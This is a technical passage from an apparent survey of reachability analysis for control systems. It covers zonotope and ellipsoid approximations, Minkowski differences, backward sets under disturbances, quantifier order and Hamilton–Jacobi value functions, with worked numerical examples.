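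Serry and Liu test their method on an example whose exact reachable set is known. A cart starts at rest at position 0. Its speed x₁ and position x₂ obey x₁′ = u₁ and x₂′ = x₁ + u₂, where both inputs lie between 0 and 1. After one unit of time, the reachable set consists of the states with 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and

x₁²/2 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ − x₁²/2.

Although X₀ is a point and U is a square, two edges of this set are curved, so no zonotope can match it exactly.

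### Ellipsoids that touch the reachable set

Kurzhanski and Varaiya approximate such sums with ellipsoids. They define the ellipsoid with centre c and shape matrix Q as the set of points x with (x − c)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1, so Q is the inverse of the matrix in the earlier definition. An ellipse with shape matrix diag(4, 1) extends 2 from its centre along the first axis and 1 along the second.

The centres of two ellipsoids simply add up, so let both be zero. For shape matrices Q₁ and Q₂ and a chosen direction ℓ, the *external* ellipsoid has the shape matrix

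Q₊ = (p₁ + p₂)(Q₁/p₁ + Q₂/p₂), where pᵢ = √(ℓᵀQᵢℓ).

The *internal* ellipsoid has the shape matrix

Q₋ = MᵀM, where M = Q₁^½ + S·Q₂^½.

Here Q^½ is the symmetric positive definite matrix whose square is Q, and S is a rotation that turns Q₂^½ℓ to point in the same direction as Q₁^½ℓ.

Comparing how far the sets extend in a direction v, meaning the greatest value of v·x, shows why these formulas work. An ellipsoid extends by √(vᵀQv), which is the length of Q^½v, and the Minkowski sum extends as far as its two parts together. The internal ellipsoid extends by the length of Mv, which by the triangle inequality is at most the length of Q₁^½v plus that of Q₂^½v. It therefore never extends farther than the sum, and it extends equally far in the direction ℓ because the two vectors that add up to Mℓ point the same way. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the external ellipsoid extends at least as far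 as the sum in every direction, and equally far in the direction ℓ.

For example, suppose the system x′ = u starts in the ellipse with shape matrix diag(4, 1) and takes inputs from the ellipse with shape matrix diag(1, 4). After one unit of time, its reachable set is the sum of the two ellipses. For ℓ = (1, 0), no rotation is needed, and M = diag(2, 1) + diag(1, 2) = diag(3, 3), so the internal ellipse is a circle of radius 3. For ℓ = (1, 1), p₁ and p₂ are equal, so the external shape matrix is 2(Q₁ + Q₂) = diag(10, 10), which gives a circle of radius √10, or about 3.16.

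The inner circle touches the boundary of the true set at (±3, 0) and (0, ±3), and the outer circle touches it at (±√5, ±√5). The Hausdorff distance between the circles is about 0.16, and the inner circle has 90% of the outer circle's area. Neither radius can be improved, because the true set extends 3 along the axes and √10 along the diagonals.

For ℓ = (1, 1), the internal ellipse extends √10 along that diagonal but only about 2.53 along the other, so it reaches the point (√5, √5), which the inner circle misses. If ℓ takes every direction, the union of the internal ellipsoids is the exact set, because each boundary point lies in one of them, together with the segment from that point to the common centre. The intersection of the external ellipsoids is also the exact set, because together they limit its extent in every direction. With finitely many directions, the union and the intersection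 bound the set from inside and outside. The convex hull of the union is also an inner approximation, because the exact set is convex.

For a system that evolves over time, differential equations add the effect of the inputs continuously. If P is the shape matrix of the input set, the shape matrices of the two ellipsoids obey

X₊′ = AX₊ + X₊Aᵀ + πX₊ + P/π, where π = √(ℓᵀPℓ)/√(ℓᵀX₊ℓ), and

X₋′ = AX₋ + X₋Aᵀ + X₋^½·S·P^½ + P^½·Sᵀ·X₋^½,

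where S turns P^½ℓ to point the same way as X₋^½ℓ. The direction must change with the system, following ℓ′ = −Aᵀℓ, for the ellipsoids to keep touching the reachable set. In the example, A is zero, so ℓ stays constant, and solving these equations gives the same two circles.

Serry and Liu point out that a more accurate union requires more directions and that non-convex unions are hard to analyse. The ellipsoidal method also assumes that one can compute the matrix exponential and its integrals exactly, which is rarely possible.

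### Inputs that stay constant within each step

Zonotopes avoid unions of many ellipsoids because the sum of two zonotopes is another zonotope. But the integral in the formula for R(t) allows the input to change at every moment, so it generally isn't a zonotope. Serry (2020), in *Convergent Under-Approximations of Reachable Sets and Tubes for Linear Uncertain Systems*, restricts the inputs instead. He divides the time into N equal steps of length τ and considers only inputs that stay constant within each step. For a constant matrix A, this gives

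Λ₀ = X₀ and Λᵢ = exp(τA)Λᵢ₋₁ ⊕ (∫₀^τ exp(sA) ds)U.

The last term is a single matrix applied to U, so every Λᵢ is a zonotope if X₀ and U are. Each Λᵢ is an inner approximation because these inputs are among the permitted ones.

With a single step, the cart's inputs can't change. If it ends at speed 0.5, it must have accelerated at a constant rate of 0.5, which puts its position between 0.25 and 1.25. The true range is 0.125 to 1.375. The cart reaches 1.375 by accelerating at full rate for the first half and not at all for the second, with u₂ = 1 throughout. Two steps are enough for this input. With exact integrals, the inner set for N steps misses a fraction 1/(7N²) of the true area, which is 14% for one step, 3.6% for two and 0.04% for twenty.

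Serry proves that the inner sets converge to R(t) in Hausdorff distance as N grows, even if A varies with time. A may jump, as in a circuit that switches between two modes, or grow without limit near one moment, as long as its integral stays finite. The proof compares the effect of an arbitrary input with the effect of its average over each step of length τ. When A is constant, averaging adds an error at most proportional to τ² per step. There are T/τ steps up to the final time T, so the total error is at most proportional to τ.

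Serry and Liu remove the need for an exact matrix exponential. They cut off its series after finitely many terms, bound the error, and shrink each zonotope towards its centre before applying the approximate matrix. For example, multiplying the interval [1, 3] by exp(0.5) gives [1.649, 4.946]. The first three terms of the series add up to 1.625, which gives [1.625, 4.875], whose lower end is unreachable. Serry and Liu's formula first shrinks the interval to 88.7% of its width, which gives about [1.81, 4.69]. Using four terms gives about [1.67, 4.91], which is closer to the exact interval.

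The method still guarantees an error at most proportional to τ, but it requires sets with an interior. The shrinking depends on how narrow a set is compared with its overall size, so a nearly flat set needs many more terms. Such sets were common among Serry and Liu's randomly generated high-dimensional systems, so they divided each matrix by its norm for their timing tests. On random systems without inputs in two to ten dimensions, their inner sets had slightly larger volumes than those of Kochdumper and Althoff's method and took far less time to compute.

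### Subtracting the error of an outer approximation

Wetzlinger and colleagues obtain an inner approximation from their outer set O, whose Hausdorff distance from the reachable set R is at most a chosen ε:

I = O ⊖ B,

where B is the ball of radius ε around the origin.

This works if R is convex. Suppose p belongs to I but not to R. Since R is convex and closed, some plane has p on one side and all of R on the other. The point at distance ε from p, directly away from the plane, belongs to O because O contains the whole ball of radius ε around p. But this point is more than ε from every point of R, which contradicts the bound on O.

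If the set has a hole, such a plane may not exist. Let R be the ring of points between 1 and 2 from the origin, and let O be the full disc of radius 2. The origin is the point of O farthest from R, at a distance of 1, so ε = 1. Subtracting a ball of radius 1 from O leaves a disc of radius 1, which fills the hole in the ring. Only the edge of this disc is reachable, so the disc is not an inner approximation of R.

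The reachable set of a linear system at a single time is convex under the usual assumptions, but the set reached over a time interval may not be. For example, a turning square sweeps out a shape with a shallow notch in each side, and the subtraction can fill the tip of a notch. The proof above therefore covers only sets at single times, while Wetzlinger and colleagues' verification algorithm uses sets over short intervals.

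No simple formula gives the difference between a zonotope and a ball, so the algorithm replaces the ball with a polytope that contains it. A point p belongs to the new difference if p + v lies in O for every corner v of the polytope, so the difference is the intersection of the shifted copies O − v. Each copy is a zonotope, but their intersection is generally only a *constrained zonotope*, a zonotope whose coefficients also have to satisfy linear equations. Each copy has its own set of coefficients, and the equations require every set to give the same point.

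The number of copies depends on the number of corners. A box around the ball has 2ⁿ corners in n dimensions, so Wetzlinger and colleagues use a cross-polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a diamond, which has only 2n. But its corners are ε√n from the centre, or 10ε in 100 dimensions. The algorithm compensates by computing an outer set that is √n times more accurate.

The subtraction can also make the gap between I and O larger than ε. If O is a square, subtracting the ball moves each corner inward by ε√2. If O has a 10-degree corner, the nearest point of I is about 11.5ε from that corner. O is within ε of R, so most of the gap at such a sharp corner lies between I and R. When some variables start at exactly known values and no uncertain input affects them, R is flat, so I is always empty. This happens in Wetzlinger and colleagues' model of an autonomous car, which includes the planned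 path in the state.

The table gives running times for this method and for Serry and Liu's. The two groups used different computers. For the space station, which violates its specification, the time includes repeatedly tightening ε until the inner set proved the violation.

| Method | System | Variables | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serry and Liu | Cart, 20 steps | 2 | under 0.003 |
| Serry and Liu | Published example, 100 steps | 5 | 0.028 |
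| Serry and Liu | Random systems, 100 steps | 10 to 50 | under 0.25 |
| Serry and Liu | Random system, 100 steps | 200 | under 7 |
| Wetzlinger and colleagues | Electrical circuit, ε = 0.04 | 2 | 0.26 |
| Wetzlinger and colleagues | Electrical circuit, ε = 0.01 | 2 | 0.55 |
| Wetzlinger and colleagues | Space station module, no varying inputs | 273 | 10 |
| Wetzlinger and colleagues | Space station module, three varying inputs | 270 | 191 |

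### Backward sets with a controller and a disturbance

Subtraction is unavoidable when a controller has to steer the system into a target despite a disturbance. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Scalable Zonotopic Under-approximation of Backward Reachable Sets for Uncertain Linear Systems*, consider systems of the form

xₖ₊₁ = Axₖ + Buₖ + Ewₖ,

where the controller picks u from U without knowing the disturbance w from W. If X₀ is now the target and A is invertible, the states that can reach it in k + 1 steps are

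Xₖ₊₁ = A⁻¹(Xₖ ⊖ EW ⊕ (−BU)).

In the room example, suppose the target is again 0 to 3 degrees, the weather contributes up to one degree either way, and a heating and cooling system up to half a degree either way. Subtracting the weather from [0, 3] leaves [1, 2], adding the control gives [0.5, 2.5], and undoing the halving gives [1, 5]. From any of these temperature differences, the controller can bring the room into the target within an hour.

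Exact computation with general polytopes involves eliminating u from a system of inequalities, which typically limits it to about four state variables. Yang and Ozay keep every set a zonotope. The difference between two zonotopes is easy to compute if the first has generators gᵢ and the second has generators αᵢgᵢ, with each αᵢ between 0 and 1. The result has generators (1 − αᵢ)gᵢ. They therefore use a linear program to find a small zonotope of this form that contains EW.

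For example, let the target be the earlier hexagon with generators (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the disturbance set be the diamond with corners (±0.2, 0) and (0, ±0.2). A hexagon with generators a tenth as long contains the diamond. Subtracting this smaller hexagon from the target shortens each of the target's generators by a tenth, and the result is exactly the difference between the target and the diamond. In higher dimensions some of the difference is usually lost, but Yang and Ozay expect the loss to be modest because disturbances tend to be small compared with the target.

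Subtracting an outer enclosure of the disturbance set EW from the target removes too much, so the result is an inner approximation of the backward set. Yang and Ozay also compute a zonotope inside EW. Subtracting it removes too little, which gives an outer approximation. Repeating both computations at every step produces a two-sided bound on the set of states from which the controller can succeed.

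Each step adds the generators of the control set, so the zonotopes grow more complex over time. To limit this, Yang and Ozay replace pairs of generators with their sum or difference, which always gives a smaller set. In the hexagon, replacing (1, 0) and (0, 1) with their difference, (1, −1), leaves a parallelogram of area 8, compared with the original 12, while using their sum, (1, 1), leaves only a line segment because the third generator points the same way. Yang and Ozay pick generators that are short or nearly parallel, then choose whichever combination is longer and closer to perpendicular to the remaining generators.

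Zonotopes can't represent the intersection of a backward set with general limits on the state, but constrained zonotopes can. In *Efficient Backward Reachability Using the Minkowski Difference of Constrained Zonotopes*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extend the method to constrained zonotopes. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a compact exact description of a constrained zonotope minus a zonotope. Such an algorithm would also solve the problem of checking whether the first set contains the second, which is true exactly when the difference contains the origin. Wetzlinger and colleagues' exact formula is consistent with this result because its size grows with the number of corners of the subtracted set. Their cross-polytope has few corners, but a zonotope with few generators can have exponentially many. Yang and colleagues use a linear program to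 find an inner approximation of the difference in polynomial time.

### Linearization error as a disturbance

To apply these methods to a nonlinear system xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ) + wₖ, Yang and colleagues replace f with a linear function near a chosen state and control value. They enclose the difference between the two functions in a zonotope L and treat it as an additional disturbance. They then shrink the target by L ⊕ W instead of W alone. If the linear model reaches the smaller target, the real system reaches the original one for any error in L and any disturbance in W.

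A bound on the error was not enough for forward inner approximations, because the error might jump and leave some of the claimed states with no initial state that leads to them. Backward sets don't have this problem, because each of their states only has to end up somewhere in the target. The system doesn't have to be able to reach every part of the target.

However, L has to cover the error at every state in the backward set, which is still unknown when the method chooses L. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, therefore start from a planned trajectory and draw a box around each of its states and control values. If r lists the half-widths of a box, the error in the ith coordinate is at most

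½·rᵀHᵢr,

where the entries of Hᵢ bound the absolute second derivatives of the ith coordinate of f within the box. The backward set may not extend outside the box, so the bound is valid for every state in it.

The box should be neither too large nor too small. For example, suppose the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + 0.1xₖ² + uₖ + wₖ has the target [−1, 1], controls in [−0.2, 0.2] and disturbances in [−0.1, 0.1]. Linearizing at zero gives xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ + wₖ, with an error of at most 0.1r² on the box [−r, r]. This error and the disturbance shrink the target to a half-width of 0.9 − 0.1r², and the control adds 0.2.

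| Half-width of the box, r | Error bound | Half-width before the limit | Backward set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 1.075 | [−0.5, 0.5] |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | [−1, 1] |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | [−0.7, 0.7] |

The box limits the result when r = 0.5, and the error bound limits it when r = 2. The best choice is r = 1. The true backward set around zero is about [−1.26, 1], so the method gives the upper end exactly but falls short by about a quarter at the lower end. The actual error, 0.1x², is never negative, but the method allows for errors of either sign. Xu and colleagues optimise the box sizes together with the backward sets.

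Yang and colleagues use two strategies, scaling the set and splitting it. Scaling handles convex state limits and works over more steps. Splitting gives larger backward sets over a few steps but becomes difficult over many. It can also handle obstacles, including sets of starting states whose trajectories pass an obstacle on different sides. In their experiments, constrained zonotopes gave larger inner approximations than Yang and Ozay's zonotopes, especially when the state was limited.

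## Control inputs, disturbances and the order of quantifiers

Yang and Ozay's controller has to choose the control input u before it can measure the disturbance w. A controller that could measure w first would have a backward reachable set at least as large. A system with both a control input and a disturbance therefore has several reachable sets, and we can't draw conclusions from an approximation until we know which set it approximates.

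### Three reachable sets from one step

Suppose a boat at position 0 moves to z = u + w in one step. The engine contributes u, between −1 and 1, and the current contributes w, between −0.5 and 0.5.

| Set | A position z belongs to it if | What the controller knows | For the boat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal | some u and some w lead to z | Irrelevant, since w may help | [−1.5, 1.5] |
| Robust | for every w, some u leads to z | w, before it chooses u | [−0.5, 0.5] |
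| Open-loop | some u leads to z for every w | Only the range of w | Empty |

The boat reaches 1.5 only with full engine power and a favourable current. It can reach 0.5 in any current, because even a current of −0.5 requires only u = 1. But the controller must know the current to choose the right u. If the controller chooses u without knowing the current, the boat can end anywhere between u − 0.5 and u + 0.5, so no single position is guaranteed.

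The open-loop set lies inside the robust set, because a control that works for every disturbance still works when the choice of control can depend on the disturbance. The robust set lies inside the maximal set.

The word "robust" can mislead here, because Goubault and Putot use it for the order in the table but point out that the classical order puts the control first. Their definition also lets the initial state depend on the disturbance. In one of their examples, a cannon fires a projectile whose mass lies between 11 and 15, and the launch speed and angle can vary within limits. Their inner approximation of the robust set covers a whole target region, so for every mass and every point of the region, some permitted launch hits that point. Each mass may require a different launch, so a gunner can rely on this guarantee only if they know the projectile's mass.

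### Tolerances and observations between steps

*Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* notes that requiring a system to reach an exact point despite an unknown disturbance is usually too strict. The paper relaxes the requirement by allowing a small error in the final state or by letting the system reach the point at any time before a deadline. If the boat may miss its destination by up to 0.5, the open-loop set is no longer empty but equal to [−1, 1], because the controller can set u to the desired position and the current carries the boat at most 0.5 away from it.

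Observing the effect of the disturbance also helps. Suppose the boat makes a second move u₁ between −1 and 1, this time in still water, and the controller measures the boat's position before choosing u₁. It can then guarantee any exact position in [−1.5, 1.5]. To reach 1.5, it first uses full power, which brings the boat to somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and then covers the remaining distance. The order of quantifiers is "some u₀, for every w₀, some u₁". If the controller has to fix both moves in advance, it again can't guarantee any exact position.

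If an unknown current also acts during the second move, no controller can guarantee an exact position. A controller that observes the boat between the moves can still bring it to within 0.5 of any position in [−1.5, 1.5]. One that fixes both moves in advance can only guarantee an error of at most 1.

If a controller observes the state at every step, the quantifiers "there exists" and "for all" alternate many times. In continuous time, the control and the disturbance can change at every moment, and the theory of differential games specifies what each side knows about the other.

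### May-reach and must-reach sets

The same question arises for backward sets, even with a single input. The *may-reach* set of a target contains the states from which some input leads to the target, and the *must-reach* set contains those from which every input does. Mitchell calls them the maximal and minimal backward reachable sets. Wetzlinger and Althoff use the same names for sets with two competing inputs. If the target is unsafe and the input is a disturbance, every state outside the may-reach set is safe. If the input is a control, the unsafe target is unavoidable only from states in the must-reach set.

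A must-reach set has to cover a time interval, not just separate moments. In one of Mitchell's examples, the state obeys x′ = b − 2, where the input b lies between −1 and 1, and the unsafe states are [−1, 0]. The state falls at a rate between 1 and 3, so every trajectory that starts at 1 enters the unsafe states by time 1. But there is no single moment at which all these trajectories are unsafe, because a fast one can leave before a slow one arrives. Checking each moment separately would therefore lead to the wrong conclusion that some input keeps a trajectory from this start safe.

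Mitchell also shows why a forward set can't replace the backward must-reach set. A vehicle moves to the right at speed 1 and can steer up or down at a speed of at most 1. It starts at a horizontal position between 0 and 2, and an obstacle occupies the horizontal positions between 5 and 7. The vehicle has at least three units of time to steer, so it can always avoid an obstacle that extends 2 above and below the centre line. If the obstacle extends 4 above and below the line, a vehicle that starts at (2, 0) can't avoid it.

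The forward counterpart of the must-reach set contains the states that the vehicle reaches from some start under every steering signal. It gives the wrong answer in two of the four cases.

| Height of start region | Height of obstacle | Can the vehicle always avoid it? | Forward set meets obstacle | Backward set meets start region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2 | ±2 | Yes | No | No |
| ±4 | ±2 | Yes | Yes | No |
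| ±2 | ±4 | No | No | Yes |
| ±4 | ±4 | No | Yes | Yes |

In the forward definition, the start is chosen after the steering signal, so different signals can reach the same state from different starts. A real vehicle has one start, which is fixed before the steering signal is chosen.

This distinction undermines a conclusion that Goubault and Putot draw from the earlier car example. Their outer approximation of the forward set for "every parameter value, some start" contains no position of 0.95 or more. They conclude that some parameter values keep the car below 0.95 from every start. But the equation can be solved exactly for constant parameters, and even with the permitted values that make the car slowest, a car that starts at position 0.1 with speed 0.1 reaches about 0.96 by time 4.

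The forward set misses these positions because the car's position at a given time depends on the parameters. At time 3.8, the car is between about 0.940 and 0.954 with the slowest parameter values, depending on where it starts, but above 0.96 with some faster values, wherever it starts. No position at that time is therefore common to all parameter values, although the car passes 0.95 at some time with each of them.

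Backward sets are most prone to numerical problems when a system brings neighbouring trajectories together, because running the system backward drives them apart and magnifies errors. For a model of an electronic toggle circuit, Mitchell estimates that errors could grow by a factor of e¹⁰⁰⁰ or more.

When a system has both a control and a disturbance, the order of quantifiers determines what a backward set can be used to prove. In the table, each set covers a time interval. For unsafe states, the proof requires an outer approximation that contains no initial state, and for a goal, it requires an inner approximation that contains every initial state.

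| Target | The set contains the states from which | What the proof establishes for each initial state |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | some u and some w lead to the target | Every u is safe for every w |
| Unsafe | for every u, some w leads to the target | Some u is safe for every w |
| Unsafe | some w leads to the target for every u | For every w, some u is safe |
| Goal | every u and every w lead to the target | Every u succeeds for every w |
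| Goal | some u leads to the target for every w | Some u succeeds for every w |
| Goal | for every w, some u leads to the target | For every w, some u succeeds |

For a single step x + u + w into a goal K, the order of the quantifiers determines the order of two Minkowski operations. Yang and Ozay's formula subtracts the disturbance first, so the good starts are (K ⊖ W) ⊕ (−U). If the controller knows w before choosing u, they are (K ⊕ (−U)) ⊖ W. With the boat's ranges and the goal [−0.4, 0.4], the first formula gives the empty set and the second gives [−0.9, 0.9]. With the wider goal [−1, 1], both give [−1.5, 1.5], so knowing the current makes no difference.

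Goubault and Putot describe a way to handle the order "some u for every w" with methods designed for the opposite order. For each control signal on a finite list, one computes an inner approximation of the states from which every disturbance leads to the goal, and removes from it an outer approximation of the states from which some disturbance leads to the unsafe states. The union of these sets is an inner approximation of the states from which some control signal reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states under every disturbance. A finite list isn't enough for an outer approximation if other signals are permitted, because one of them might succeed from additional states.

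### Robust mean-value bounds

The mean-value bounds add up how much each input can change a function's value. Goubault and Putot's *Robust under-approximations and application to reachability of non-linear control systems with disturbances* (2020) extends them to the order "for every w, some u" by subtracting the effect of the disturbance.

Let the control range over an interval of radius r_u and the disturbance over one of radius r_w, and let c be the centre of both ranges. Suppose the function f changes with the control at an absolute rate between m_u and M_u, and with the disturbance at a rate between m_w and M_w. The inner approximation of the robust set is then

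f(c) ± (m_u·r_u − M_w·r_w),

and the outer approximation is

f(c) ± (M_u·r_u − m_w·r_w).

The inner approximation assumes the weakest control and the strongest disturbance, while the outer one assumes the reverse. If a half-width is negative, the approximation is empty.

For example, let f = u² − 2w, with both inputs between 2 and 3. At the centre, f is 1.25. The absolute value of its derivative is between 4 and 6 for u, and 2 for w. Both radii are 0.5, so the inner approximation is 1.25 ± (2 − 1) = [0.25, 2.25] and the outer one is 1.25 ± (3 − 1) = [−0.75, 3.25]. The exact robust set is [0, 3].

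The rates for the control have to hold for all values of both inputs, but the rates for the disturbance only have to hold with the control at its centre, because the proof changes the disturbance first and then the control. In the earlier example of a product, now with a disturbance w between 3 and 5 and a control u between 1 and 3, the robust set is [5, 9]. In their 2019 paper, Goubault and Putot bounded the disturbance's rate over all values of u, which gives the single point 8 as the inner approximation and [4, 12] as the outer one. With u fixed at its centre, 2, the disturbance's rate is exactly 2, and the bounds improve to [7, 9] and [5, 11].

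As before, Taylor models extend the bounds to differential equations, and running the equation in reverse gives backward sets. Goubault and Putot computed the states from which a vehicle with a limited turning rate can reach a small square target at time 0.5. The computation took two seconds with or without disturbances. Without disturbances, the result looked very similar to a published one from a method based on value functions, though they could compare only plots.

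They also analysed a hovering quadrotor with ten state variables. Without wind, the analysis took 1.28 seconds with constant controls and 6.49 seconds with controls that could vary over time. With wind, the inner approximations of the robust and maximal sets were close, which shows that the wind had little effect on where the quadrotor could go.

The method treats time-varying inputs as constant within each short time interval. In an inner approximation, this restriction is harmless for controls, as it was in Serry's method, but not for disturbances. A controller may be able to compensate for every disturbance that changes only between intervals, but not for one that changes within them. The robust inner approximation is therefore guaranteed only for disturbances that are constant within each interval.

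### Any order of quantifiers

*Guaranteed approximations of arbitrarily quantified reachability problems* handles any sequence of "for all" and "there exists". For a linear function with one output, the paper gives an exact formula, which amounts to going through the variables from last to first. The starting interval is the function's value at the centre, with half-width zero. Each "there exists" variable adds its largest possible effect to the half-width, and each "for all" variable subtracts its own. If a subtraction would make the half-width negative, the set is empty.

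When the controller observes the boat between moves, the order is "some u₀, for every w₀, some u₁". The calculation goes backward from a single point. First u₁ widens it to an interval of half-width 1, then w₀ narrows the interval to 0.5, and u₀ widens it to 1.5. If the controller fixes both moves in advance, w₀ comes last in the order, so the backward calculation starts with it. A single point cannot be narrowed, so the resulting set is empty.

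For a linear function with one output, the half-width of a non-empty result is the total effect of the "there exists" variables minus that of the "for all" variables, whatever their order. Learning the disturbance earlier can therefore make an empty set non-empty, but it can't enlarge a set that is already non-empty.

For nonlinear functions, the method replaces each effect with a bound. The inner approximation uses the smallest effect of each "there exists" variable and the largest effect of each "for all" variable, and the outer approximation does the opposite. When there are several outputs, the method assigns each "there exists" variable to a single output, as the simpler mean-value method does. For the earlier linear function with two outputs and four inputs, the order "some x₁, for every x₂, some x₃ and x₄" gives an inner box of [−1, 5] × [−3, 1] and an outer box of [−3, 7] × [−7, 5].

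The bounds were much closer for the forward position of a vehicle moving at a speed of about 1. The vehicle starts between −0.1 and 0.1, and a disturbance can change its forward speed by up to 0.01. The bounds describe the positions it can be sure to pass within 0.5 units of time, so the order is "some start and steering, for every disturbance, some time". The inner approximation is [−0.095, 0.590] and the outer one is [−0.1, 0.605], a width ratio of about 0.97. A general-purpose method in Mathematica found [−0.1, 0.595] for a simplified model in about 25 seconds, but timed out when computing the position and heading together.

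In the paper's benchmarks, the computation took 28 seconds for a random linear function with 2,000 variables and 1,000 alternations of "for all" and "there exists". It took 149 seconds for a nonlinear vehicle model with 50 control steps and 104 variables, but the accuracy of that result is unknown because sampling was too slow for a comparison. In a small nonlinear example with three variables, the inner approximation was a third as wide as the sampled estimate, and the outer approximation was about twice as wide.

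### When the two bounds use different orders

The two approximations in a two-sided bound must approximate the same set, so they must use the same order of quantifiers. This rule is easy to break by accident, because an outer approximation meant for a safety proof often treats the control as another uncertain input and so encloses the maximal set, whereas an inner approximation meant to show what a controller can achieve despite disturbances lies inside the robust or open-loop set.

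Suppose I is an inner approximation of the robust set R₁ and O is an outer approximation of the maximal set R₂. Then

I ⊆ R₁ ⊆ R₂ ⊆ O, and so d(I, O) ≥ d(R₁, R₂).

This holds because the point of R₂ farthest from R₁ belongs to O and is at least as far from I as it is from R₁. Refining either approximation can't bring the gap below this distance. For the boat's single step, the distance is 1, and the width ratio can't exceed 1/3. For u² − 2w, the robust set is [0, 3] and the maximal set is [−2, 5], so the distance is 2.

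The table gives the width ratios for u² − 2w. The inner approximation of its maximal set is [−1.75, 4.25], and the outer approximation is [−2.75, 5.25].

| Inner approximation of | Outer approximation of | Computed ratio | Highest possible ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal set | Maximal set | 0.75 | 1 |
| Robust set | Robust set | 0.50 | 1 |
| Robust set | Maximal set | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The mixed gap is still a valid upper limit on the error of O, because I also lies inside the maximal set. But most of the gap may come from the disturbance rather than the computation, so shortening the time steps or raising the order of the Taylor models may do little to reduce it. Replacing I with an inner approximation of the maximal set would give a better estimate of O's error.

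Combining an inner approximation of the maximal set with an outer approximation of the robust set is worse, because the gap between them bounds neither one's error. Goubault and Putot point out that the inner approximation need not even lie inside the outer one. In their product example, the robust set is [5, 9] and the maximal set is [3, 15], but both approximations are [4, 12], so the gap is zero even though neither approximation is exact.

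## Backward sets from value functions, pavings and polynomial optimization

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability uses a value function to describe a continuous-time game between a control and a disturbance. The function's sign at each state shows whether the control can force the system into the target from there.

### The value of a reach game

Let g be a function that is at most zero on the target and positive outside it, such as the distance to the target's edge, counted as negative inside. The score of a trajectory is the lowest value that g takes along it, so it is at most zero exactly when the trajectory enters the target. One player chooses the control to make the score low, and the other chooses the disturbance to make it high. The value V(x, τ) is the score from state x with τ units of time left when both play optimally. The backward reachable set consists of the states where V is at most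 zero, since from these the control can bring the system into the target within time τ whatever the disturbance does, while from any other state the disturbance can prevent this.

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, state the Hamilton–Jacobi equation for a disturbance that seeks the target. If the control seeks the target and the disturbance can react to it at once, the equation is

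∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, min over u of max over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d) }, with V(x, 0) = g(x).

- The left-hand side is the rate at which the value changes as the remaining time grows.
- The gradient ∇V lists the slopes of V along each coordinate. Its dot product with the velocity f(x, u, d) is the rate at which V changes as the state moves.
- The inner minimum and maximum select the control that lowers V fastest against the worst disturbance.
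- The minimum with 0 reflects that extra time can't worsen the score, which depends only on the trajectory's best moment. Without it, the equation describes the states from which the control can have the system in the target exactly at the end.
- With no time left, the score is the value of g at the current state.

V can have kinks, where its gradient doesn't exist, so we use a more general kind of solution, called a viscosity solution. V is the equation's only viscosity solution.

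For example, let x′ = u + d, with u between −1 and 1 and d between −0.5 and 0.5. The target is [−1, 1], so g(x) = |x| − 1. The control can approach the target at a speed of at least 0.5, and the value is

V(x, τ) = |x| − 1 − 0.5τ if |x| ≥ 0.5τ, and −1 otherwise.

The slope of V is 1 or −1 where |x| > 0.5τ. The best control contributes −1 to the rate of change and the worst disturbance contributes 0.5, so the right-hand side of the equation is −0.5, which matches the left-hand side. With two units of time left, V is zero at |x| = 2, and the backward set is [−2, 2].

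### From an error bound to a two-sided bound

Few systems have a formula for V, so standard solvers compute it at the points of a grid and estimate its slopes from neighbouring points. The computed set can be accurate, but Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that it is generally not guaranteed to be either an inner or an outer approximation. The numerical error can have either sign, so the set may both include unreachable states and miss reachable ones.

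For some schemes, a theorem by Crandall and Lions bounds the error by a constant times the square root of the time step, so making the bound ten times smaller requires a time step a hundred times shorter. But the rate alone doesn't give the size of the error on a particular grid, and Solanki and colleagues note that it is hard to predict how fine a grid has to be.

A proven limit on the error solves the problem. Suppose a computed function W differs from V by at most ε everywhere. If W(x) ≤ −ε, then V(x) ≤ 0, so x belongs to the backward set. Conversely, if x belongs to the backward set, then V(x) ≤ 0 and so W(x) ≤ ε. This gives

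{x : W(x) ≤ −ε} ⊆ {x : V(x) ≤ 0} ⊆ {x : W(x) ≤ ε}.

In the example, the true set has radius 2. If ε = 0.1 and W equals V, the inner set has radius 1.9 and the outer set 2.1. If W is too high by 0.1 everywhere, the radii are 1.8 and 2.0.

W rises by 2ε between the edges of the two sets. If its slope there is s, the edges are about 2ε/s apart, which is 0.2 in the example. Even a small error therefore leaves a wide gap between the edges when the value function is flat there. The function g(x) = (|x| − 1)³ describes the same target, but V then becomes (|x| − 2)³ near the edge of the backward set and has zero slope at the edge. With the same ε of 0.1, the two sets have radii 1.54 and 2.46.

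The inner set can also be empty. This happens with the original g when W equals V and ε is 1.1, because V is never below −1.

### Bounding the value cell by cell

Tabbara and colleagues compute a lower and an upper bound on the value for each cell of a grid, for discrete-time systems with a control but no disturbance. Their value function has the opposite sign, so it is positive where the control can steer the system to the target while avoiding a set of failure states.

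The method needs a Lipschitz constant for the system, a limit on how much one step can multiply the distance between two states. In the room example without weather, the constant is 0.5. For the cell from 1.9 to 2.1, the algorithm simulates the centre, 2, which moves to 1. Every state in the cell is within 0.1 of the centre, so its successor is within 0.05 of 1.

The range of successors may overlap several cells. For each control, the lower bound uses the worst of these cells and the upper bound uses the best. The algorithm then picks the best control for each bound and repeats the calculation over the whole grid. If it discounts later outcomes slightly, both bounds are valid after every round, so it can stop at any time. This discounting doesn't change the sign of the true value.

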